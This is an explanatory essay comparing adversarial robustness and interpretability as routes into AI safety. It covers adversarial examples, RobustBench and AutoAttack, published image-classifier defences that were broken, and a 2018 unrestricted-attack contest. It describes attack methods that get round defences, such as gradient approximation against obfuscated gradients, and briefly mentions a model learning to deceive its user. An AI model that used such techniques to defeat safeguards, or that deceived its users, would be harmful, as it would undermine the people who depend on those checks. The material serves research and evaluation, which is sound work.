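# Adversarial robustness and interpretability as routes into AI safety

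## How a research field can lead people into AI safety

AI safety is research on how to find, prevent and limit unintended behaviour in artificial intelligence systems. Many people first come to work on it through a neighbouring part of machine learning, here called an *entry field*. One entry field is *adversarial robustness*, the study of how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. It took shape from about 2014. Another is *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by studying its weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the numbers that a given input produces inside it). Newcomers began to enter AI safety through this field from about 2020. Whether the two fields led people to the same places, and why, matters to anyone funding, teaching or choosing a field.

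### A cat and a curve

Robustness researchers study errors like the one shown in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*, a 2017 post by the small research group labsix. The post includes a slightly altered photograph of a tabby cat that Google's image classifier InceptionV3 labelled as guacamole. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, a member of the group, produced the effect by changing each colour value by at most 2/255 of its range, less than one per cent, and a person still sees the same cat. Guacamole was an arbitrary choice from a thousand categories.

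The altered cat is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has chosen to make a model err. The classifier labels it correctly again if it is rotated slightly, and some researchers had taken this fragility as a sign that such inputs would not work outside a computer. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) looked for alterations that survive rotation, zoom and blur, and made a 3D-printed turtle that InceptionV3 labelled a rifle from every viewpoint.

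The interpretability example comes from an older Google network, InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described units in it that respond to curved lines. (A unit, or neuron, is one of the network's small calculating elements.) Google had trained the network to name objects in photographs, without training it specifically to detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues tested whether "curve detector" was a fair description of one of these units, catalogue number 3b:379. They generated images that made the unit respond as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They also drew artificial curves and found that the unit's response depended strongly on orientation but hardly at all on colour or brightness. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each, and the sorting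 matched the responses fairly well.

But one unit in the same network responds to several different things: cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a later study, reports more curve detectors that researchers miss when they inspect neurons one at a time.

Which work counts as "mechanistic" is partly a matter of convention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: the analysis must deal with the inside of the model, and it must support causal claims by intervening there, for instance by switching a component off and watching what changes. Much of the older and larger body of work on explaining AI decisions fails one or both. A map of which pixels influenced a decision, for example, doesn't explain how the model got from those pixels to the decision.

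Research on unit 3b:379 connects the two fields. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve moved the unit's response by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues suggested studying adversarial attacks on single neurons to learn how to protect whole models. Still, someone could spend a doctorate on either the cat or the curve without ever having to think about disaster.

### Three tests

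*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. Catastrophic risks and alignment failures overlap, but either can occur without the other. A model that helps a terrorist as asked poses a catastrophic risk even though it is aligned with its user. Other failures of alignment, such as a chatbot flattering people against its designers' wishes, will probably not cause any deaths.

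"AI safety" is a looser term than "adversarial robustness" or "interpretability". *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it a "fuzzy catch-all" and uses it to cover both fields. Under that broad definition, anyone who works on robustness or interpretability is already in AI safety, so asking whether either field led them there reveals little. Catastrophic risk is a stricter standard, which can be applied with three tests.

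A field passes the *recruitment* test if it drew people who were not already worried about AI. It passes the *attention* test if its daily work kept them thinking about catastrophic risk, which depends on what they measured and what they could get published. It passes the *destination* test if its people later worked on that risk.

Recruitment into AI safety is hard to establish because few people leave a dated record of what worried them. Funding and affiliation give a rough substitute. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a language model's classification of every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on titles and abstracts. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers classed as safety had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore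 came from outside the organised safety community, but these researchers may still have been worried about AI risk when they started, since a person can read about it for years without taking a grant. The count also misses roughly a tenth of affiliations, by the post's own estimate.

Stated motives are weak evidence of researchers' attention to AI risk, because a writer can mention deceptive AI in an introduction with one sentence. Barez and colleagues note that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They also list plain scientific curiosity among the good reasons to do the work. A researcher can thus think about catastrophic risk every day and still produce results that have no bearing on it. That researcher's field would pass the attention test, which covers what people think about but not whether their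 work helps.

Destination looks like the easiest of the three to trace, since jobs and later papers are usually public, but it is also the most likely to mislead if used on its own.

### Why the tests can conflict

A field close to mainstream machine learning can attract people who have never thought about AI catastrophe, because it offers familiar kinds of problems and publications, and perhaps a job in industry. Because the work is so familiar, little in it pushes them toward thinking about catastrophic risk. If a field puts that risk at the centre of its work, the people who stay will think about it more, but some who would have come for the technical problems will go elsewhere.

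Using where people end up working to judge a field's influence is vulnerable to a selection problem. People who already care about catastrophic risk look for a field that seems relevant to it, enter that field, and later work on catastrophic risk. The field then appears to have led them to that work, though they may have been heading there already.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people enter field A, a popular area near the mainstream, and 3% of them (30 people) later work on catastrophic risk. Another 100 people enter field B, which has close ties to the safety community, and 40% of them (40 people) do the same. B comes out ahead in both number and rate. But suppose half of B's 40 had already decided to work on catastrophic risk before they arrived and would have found another way in. Then B redirected only 20 people, fewer than A's 30.

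Field B still has the higher rate, however. If those 20 were the only committed people among its entrants, then 20 of the 80 uncommitted entrants went on to work on catastrophic risk, or 25%, compared with 3% in field A. This difference could itself be a subtler selection effect, if the uncommitted people who choose B are more open to the subject to begin with. Which field should get the next grant depends on whether B can take in more similar people and on how much an extra place in each field costs.

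Field A's total also needs a discount. Suppose one machine learning researcher in a hundred would have taken up catastrophic risk whatever field they had entered. That removes 10 of A's 30 and about one of B's 20, leaving 20 against 19. A's lead nearly disappears because of a one per cent guess about what people would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe.

Keeping B's 20 committed people is worth something, because some of them might have drifted away without a mentor, a salary or a problem they could work on. But keeping people is different from changing what they work on, and a funder who wants more people in total should not confuse the two. Entry dates also make the comparison harder, because someone who entered robustness in 2015 has had eleven years to move on, and someone who entered interpretability in 2023 has had three.

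### How large the two literatures are

This calculation depends heavily on how many people enter a field, so it helps to know roughly how big the real fields are. No one has counted the entrants. There are counts of papers, though these are a poor proxy for the number of people.

The most careful comparison is the one by Toner and Acharya, published in February 2022. They worked from a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite which. A keyword search gave them 42 clusters, mostly of AI papers, in which at least 5% of the papers used safety-related terms. They read titles to cut the list to 13, then judged a random sample of titles and abstracts from each, and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters survived, three of them on robustness and two on interpretability. (The remaining three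 concerned reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people.)

| Field | Content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Many techniques, mainly for neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
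| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from networks | 1,483 | 79% |

In total, the robustness clusters contain 6,154 papers and the interpretability clusters contain 5,004. Weighting each cluster by the share of its papers that were relevant gives about 5,600 and 4,200, so the robustness literature was larger by about a third. These shares have a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, and Toner and Acharya describe their analysis as exploratory. They also found that deciding what counted as interpretability was much more of a judgement call than deciding what counted as robustness. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014 and grew fastest from about 2017.

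Mechanistic interpretability made up only a small part of the interpretability figure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for the exact term in Scopus, a database of academic publications, found 3 items in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked keywords at five large AI conferences and found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 count is about half a per cent of the papers accepted that year. Both counts are too low because they miss work that doesn't use the term, and much of the early work appeared in blog posts and online articles that neither source covers. Even so, the ten-to-one gap between the invented fields does not seem exaggerated for the early 2020s.

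Newer counts suggest that the order depends on which papers are included. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 657 interpretability papers and 298 adversarial robustness papers from 2019 to 2026. In its data, robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability has been ahead of it since 2023. But its classifier included only papers about the safety of frontier systems and put general reliability in a separate class, which is probably where most work on altered photographs went. It found just 105 safety papers of every kind for 2020 to 2022, when the CSET clusters already held thousands on robustness. The two sources cover different venues, so their counts can't be compared directly, but the gap is consistent with most robustness papers of those years containing little about advanced AI.

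Robustness research has not shrunk either. *Adversarial machine learning*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), attributes 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors in China. That is 27% of the world total, which implies around 33,000 articles worldwide. Over the period, annual output grew by 105% in China and fell by 9% in the United States. ETO's category may not match the earlier clusters, so these numbers cannot simply replace the CSET ones.

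*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) groups technical safety organisations and their full-time staff by subject. Interpretability is one of the three largest categories, while adversarial robustness is included in a miscellaneous category. This suggests that robustness does poorly on the destination test, but specialists who moved from robustness to language-model safety would no longer be counted as robustness researchers.

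### The cases in order

The careers of the people behind three founding papers run through the whole period from 2013 to 2026. The other eight cases begin as follows:

- 2018: the contest that dropped the perturbation limit
- 2019: GARD, a US defence research programme
- March 2020: the Circuits articles in the journal Distill
- October 2020: RobustBench
- 2021: Open Philanthropy's grants to both fields
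- 2022: Pragmatic AI Safety
- 2023: robustness research after language models
- 2025: the turn to measured tasks by Google DeepMind's interpretability team

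## RobustBench, a leaderboard for small image perturbations

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by how well they withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. Researchers from Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton launched it in October 2020. By then the field had agreed on what counts as a small change, but many of its published results had turned out to be wrong.

### The problem behind the ranking

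Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average. With a limit on the size of the attacker's changes, the problem is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

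Here x is an image drawn from the distribution D, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and δ is the change the attacker adds to the image. In the inner problem, the attack, the attacker picks the permitted δ that makes the loss as large as possible. E denotes the average of this worst-case loss over all images. In the outer problem, the defence, the designer picks the weights that make that average as small as possible.

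The condition under "max" is the *Lp threat model*. The attacker may change the image in any way, as long as the size of the change, measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε (epsilon). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network, which researchers call a *white-box* attack.

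Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and airplane. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The usual L-infinity limit is 8/255, so a perturbation can raise or lower every value at once, each by up to 8 on the original scale.

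These permitted changes form a cube in 3,072 dimensions. At a corner of the cube, every value has moved by the full 8/255, and the L2 length of that change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. That is about three and a half times the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10, which is 0.5. An L2 attacker who changed every value equally could move each by only about 2.3 levels. But the attacker could also change a single value by 127 levels, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit, so neither region contains the other.

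A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other, and RobustBench ranks models separately for each. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noted that training only against L-infinity attacks gives limited protection against other kinds. Robust models usually do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs, but this side effect also differs between the tests. Of the four rankings that *VanillaBench* (2026) examined, only CIFAR-10 under L2 had some robust models that kept up with ordinary ones.

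The limits are a convention that researchers chose so that a person would still give the altered image its original label. Critics have long argued that real attackers don't have to follow these limits.

### Why the scores were unreliable

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which the attack fails. A damaging change proves that the model fails on that image, but if the attack finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The score is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack produces a high score.

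The usual attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how to nudge each value to make the network more wrong. It nudges all the values, moves any that have left the permitted range back to its edge, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They then trained networks on the altered images PGD produced, a method called *adversarial training*, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under attack.

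PGD depends on a usable gradient, and a defence can remove that gradient without making the network more robust. Athalye and two co-authors examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers named *obfuscated gradients*, which are missing, wrong, random or too extreme to follow, so PGD failed to find damaging changes that existed nearby. Using new attacks, the researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partially, while staying within the limit each paper had set.

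One of their techniques targets defences that clean an image before classifying it, using a step that has no useful gradient. Because a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can run the whole defence as designed but treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly off, but good enough over many small steps. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defences were left with 0% to 9% accuracy. The other two of the nine both used forms of adversarial training, and the one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47%.

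After this, more authors tested their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed against a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, and found that most added no robustness.

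Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't give an estimate of the failure rate across the literature. They published results for every defence they initially selected, which rules out selective reporting. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. The new attacks needed no new technical tools, but someone had to study each defence to find its weaknesses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this work "cannot be automated". That has since become less true. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini and colleagues report that a group of AI agents broke 37% of real published defences without help.

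### An automatic test, and rules that make it work

A month after that paper appeared, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed an automatic test anyway. They had noticed that even authors who tried to follow the published guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, and they blamed the need to tune each attack by hand for each defence. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with nothing to tune:

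- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and starts again from the best point it has found.
- The second is the same method with a different loss. If a designer multiplies all of a network's output scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same, but it becomes so confident that the gradient rounds to zero. The new loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so the constant cancels out.
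- The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label.
- The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It queries the network up to 5,000 times per image and works from the answers alone.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

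An automatic test is hard to make reliable if good attacks need a person to design them. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem mainly by limiting which models may enter the leaderboard. A model's gradient must not be zero in general, its calculation must have no random steps, and it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, and no standard test worked well on all of them. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the rules could bias the ranking and promised to lift them if a reliable standard test appeared.

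An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The RobustBench paper reports more than 120 evaluations, about half of them for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit. The organisers also put more than 80 of the models in a free library, which researchers can use to load and test a model with a few lines of code.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks by outsiders and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished. An attack with less information should not succeed where the others failed, so such a drop suggests that the gradient is misleading. The organisers based the warning on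 a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. The paper on this defence reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack found 18.5%, and running Square Attack thirty times instead of once lowered that to 7.4%.

Outside attacks have changed the order at the top. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A modified attack lowered its score to 73.10%, so it ranks second.

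### A plateau after 2020

The best CIFAR-10 scores under the L-infinity limit show how the pace changed. They come from a copy of the RobustBench list saved in April 2026, and the years are publication years.

| Year | Best entry so far | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Yes |
| 2022 | 66.56% | Yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million, synthetic |
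| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million, synthetic |

The record rose by almost 22 points in the leaderboard's first two years and by less than 8 in the next four. The model that set the 2024 record used six thousand synthetic images for every one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It was still first on the April 2026 list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred categories, the RobustBench record is 42.66%.

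In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reported a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63%, for a randomised model outside the ranking. It used a version of AutoAttack that averages over twenty random draws. RobustBench excludes randomised models partly because this kind of averaging has missed weaknesses before, so the two figures are not comparable.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who co-wrote both of the studies that broke published defences, described this record at the Vienna Alignment Workshop in July 2024. His talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, presented his field as a warning to alignment researchers. He said that the field had produced over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very little progress on one small problem. In 2020 he had been fairly optimistic, because the best scores were rising roughly linearly and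 were on course to reach about 90% by 2024. He said they then plateaued, which slightly overstates the slowdown, since they rose by 8 points, but they were still far below the earlier trend.

He also showed a recording of himself breaking a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. The model classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the paper's own attack code on a sample, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy is probably perturbing images in the wrong direction, so he changed one character to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

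The defence appears to be Sabre. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) had already reported that correcting one line of Sabre's evaluation code reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers changed the defence twice in response, and each time another one-line edit broke it.

In a May 2024 post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini argued that the reviewers could have spotted the problem from the paper's own figures. The paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on images of handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same grey square. Since there are ten digits, no classifier can do better than 10% on identical squares.

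### What a newcomer was rewarded for

This field was attractive to new researchers because the formula gives them what Mądry and colleagues call "a clear goal" and a number that measures how far they are from it. Few areas near AI safety had either. Carlini told the workshop that he did not know how to write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model gives bomb-making instructions and 0 otherwise. Without such a function, it is hard to tell whether a defence has worked.

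Feedback also came quickly. A student could compare an idea with dozens of published models within days, and Carlini said he could check an image defence in two days. Limited computing power held some researchers back, though. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on only a quarter of the images for that reason, and few newcomers can train on 300 million extra pictures. But a paper could be published without breaking the record. Several entries aimed at faster training scored between 43% and 45% and still appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR. Other papers offered smaller networks, or new attacks tested on the models in the library.

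People also learned from this work to distrust good results. The studies of 2018 and 2020 showed that a defence could pass every test in its own paper and still be worthless, and that researchers had to attack it as hard as possible to find out. Researchers got less credit for breaking defences than for proposing them. The leaderboard lists each defence under the name of the paper that proposed it, while someone who breaks it may appear only in a note beneath the entry. Carlini, who had broken more than 30 published defences, wrote that hundreds or even thousands of people could do the same and that he was amazed so few tried. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one published at a major security conference before he did.

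A researcher could enter the field, climb the ranking and build a career there without deciding whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, or how. Leading papers gave other reasons for the work. Mądry and colleagues mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition and the detection of malicious software. Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, list three aims: general robustness, robustness to worst-case attacks and robustness to practical attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the current record, states that none of its possible consequences for society needs highlighting. ICML offered that sentence as standard wording and accepted it as sufficient, so it is weak evidence of what the researchers think.

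The leaderboard does badly on the attention test. Carlini, who had by his own account spent nearly a quarter of his life breaking these defences, introduced himself in Vienna as probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. He was being modest, and he is only one person, but the work had evidently not required him to learn much about alignment.

Some researchers did describe the work as safety research, and the machine learning researcher Alex Ray thought this made matters worse. Ray recalled with some sadness whole rooms of posters on variations of "epsilon-ball" attacks and training, which stay within the Lp limit. Researchers presented nearly all of this work as helping AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, and Ray thought nearly all of these claims were wrong. Ray was speaking from memory, gave no count of the posters, and grouped claims about robustness,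 some of which the leaderboard supports, with much bolder claims about alignment.

Ray's technical objections to adversarial training are easier to assess. Training a model on the errors its developers can find removes those errors and makes the model more useful, but it leaves the errors nobody has found. Protection against one type of attack also carries over poorly to others, as the gap between the L-infinity and L2 regions suggests. Ray did accept that adversarial training might work better if the attacks were strong and varied enough, and that it has some place in machine learning.

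Carlini's talk contains a reply to Ray, though he was not answering him. He said that he studied attackers partly because they give a good estimate of the true worst case. If someone trying to make a system fail cannot do it, chance will not do it either, because the attacker could have used any failure that chance could produce. He applied this to a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user, which should not happen by accident if a person working hard to cause it can't. On this view, worst-case testing matters even to someone who expects no attackers.

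The argument is sound, but it covers only the failures that the attacker was free to look for. A perfect score on CIFAR-10 would rule out accidental errors within 8 levels of the test photographs, but it would not cover a rotated cat and has no bearing on deception. The guarantee also requires an attacker who would have found any failure that exists, and the broken defences show how often researchers wrongly assumed they had one. So Carlini's point supports the general method of testing against a determined opponent, which researchers could also use on more dangerous systems than image classifiers. It does little to justify the posters that Ray complained about, whose results were about the small region itself.

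Carlini did not want alignment researchers to repeat the exercise. He urged them to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples, because otherwise they would lose. Newcomers to RobustBench did not have to choose a problem, because the formula, the photographs and the limit of 8/255 were already set.

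## The 2018 contest that dropped the perturbation limit

Two years before RobustBench opened, some researchers who had helped set the rules of robustness research tried to change them. By mid-2018, well over fifty papers had proposed defences against small changes to images, and many gave security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked what real attacker these defences would stop, and concluded that most of the papers described abstract games with no link to any specific security concern.

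One of the five, Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, had co-written the paper that established the norm limit as a way to score models. He and his co-authors had meant it as an easily scored toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best defences trained models directly on perturbations within the limit, and they did not seem to carry over.

### What real attackers can do

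Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by their goal (any error, or one particular error), by their knowledge of the model, by whether they move before or after the defender, and by what they can submit. Most of the argument concerns what they can submit, for which there are five cases:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody could tell | None found |
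| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Anything that carries certain content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found none. Subtlety often helps attackers, for example by giving them more time before anyone notices, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can still make an obvious one. The Lp limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change under any Lp norm.

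Pirated broadcasts show that some attackers care little about being subtle. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the original. Viewers will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television as long as they can enjoy the fight, so the pirate only has to fool the software. Pirates already do this, and some have hidden films inside 360-degree videos.

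The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a fallen stop sign. Knocking down a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also ran a small experiment on the best defence for images of handwritten digits, by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its own perturbation limit. An attack that changed only the background reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the network after a median of six tries, with no access to its weights. These failures are unsurprising because the defence was never designed for such changes, but a person can read all these digits easily.

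Many defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker who simply submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong would therefore do better against a defended model than an undefended one. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. In a passage of the same paper headed as an alternative view, he argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance between accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defended model was worth using only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

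Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers either to model their attackers on a real system or to stop presenting the work as security.

### Birds and bicycles

On 13 September 2018, Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson, engineers at Google Brain, published *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), inviting researchers to build an image classifier that never makes a confident mistake. They organised the contest with Carlini, Goodfellow and Chiyuan Zhang, also of Google, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

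*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the rules. A model looks at an image and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers have its code and weights, and may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, composites and 3D renderings. They break the model if it confidently calls a single bird a bicycle, or the reverse. The organisers wanted all the difficulty to come from the attacker, so they chose a task that people find trivial and that a model can already do perfectly on ordinary images.

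Without a perturbation limit to preserve the original label, people have to label every picture. At least three people examine each submission, and all must answer that it definitely shows a bird or a bicycle and definitely does not show the other. The bird or bicycle must also be complete, unobstructed and real, and fill at least half the picture. The contest is "unrestricted" only in that it sets no distance limit. Attackers must still deliver certain content, so the contest belongs in the fourth row of the table above.

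A model could abstain on every image an attacker sent, so to stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required a score of 80% on a private set of clean images. The main text defines this as 80% accuracy, while the appendix requires perfect accuracy on 80% of the images and lets the model abstain on the rest. The appendix version fits the purpose better, because the main text's version would admit a model that misclassifies a fifth of the clean images.

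Half the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days after the organisers "staked" it by offering a small reward for breaking it. The other half would pay those rewards. A team could also stake its own defence, and would get its money back if nobody broke it. The scheme would have paid people to break defences, work that brought little credit elsewhere in the field. But the organisers left the total prize money to be decided later.

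The paper also estimates how few of all possible pictures the old limit covers. In a picture of 229 × 229 pixels, an L-infinity limit of 16 levels leaves each pixel about 32 of its 256 possible values, or an eighth. The share of all possible pictures that lie close to a given photograph is then an eighth to the power of 52,441. Even for 40,152 photographs combined, the share is one divided by a number with more than 47,000 digits. The paper gives about 4,500 digits, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Nearly all possible pictures are static that nobody would call a bird or a bicycle, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks.

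Brown and colleagues motivated the work with the examples of a self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian and a home assistant that texts a private message to the wrong person. They wanted protection against accidents as well as attacks. Alignment researchers want something similar from much more capable systems, which Brown and colleagues did not discuss. As with RobustBench, a student could have entered the contest without thinking about catastrophic risk.

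### A warm-up without a contest

Before the contest proper came a warm-up, in which defenders faced fixed attacks. The project's code repository listed the top few models, with these scores:

| Model | Clean data | Common corruptions | Spatial grid attack | SPSA attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain baseline, trained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
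| Google Brain baseline, trained on extra bird and bicycle images | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

"Clean data" means unaltered photographs, and "common corruptions" are everyday damage such as noise and blur. The spatial attack tries many rotations and shifts of each picture. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs and keeps its changes within an L-infinity limit. The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions to search for a change that flips the answer and is small in L2 distance. Every score is accuracy at 80% coverage, which leaves out the 20% of images on which the model was least confident.

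Two of the three attacks used the old kind of perturbation limit, and those two defeated the baselines. The network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified blurred and rotated images well but misclassified almost every SPSA image.

Only two of the listed entries came from outside the organising team. Hongyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon and Xin Li of Lehigh University submitted TRADESv2. Its 95% on the boundary attack means about four confident mistakes in 80 images, and one would have been enough to lose the real contest. Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the perfect entry eleven months later. Uesato already had some connection to the contest, since the SPSA attack came from his earlier work and he had commented on drafts of the contest paper.

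A perfect score in the warm-up was weak evidence that a model was safe. Brown and colleagues had already shown that a few lines of code could stop both of the small-perturbation attacks without making a model any safer. The code added random noise to each picture and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1, which removed the signal the attacks relied on. They expected such "uninteresting defenses", so they wanted live attackers in the next phase.

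That phase was due to begin once someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up. After the December 2019 entry, the organisers wrote that they were checking it with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest seems never to have opened. There is no sign of a staked defence or a prize, and the organisers appear to have given no public explanation. Good First Issue's index entry for the repository, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, lists the last code change as 17 September 2020. The repository is now under the account of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

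Any account of the cause is a guess. The contest had no end date, and the organisers needed prize money, paid labellers and a review board to run it. They may also have doubted that any defence would last a week.

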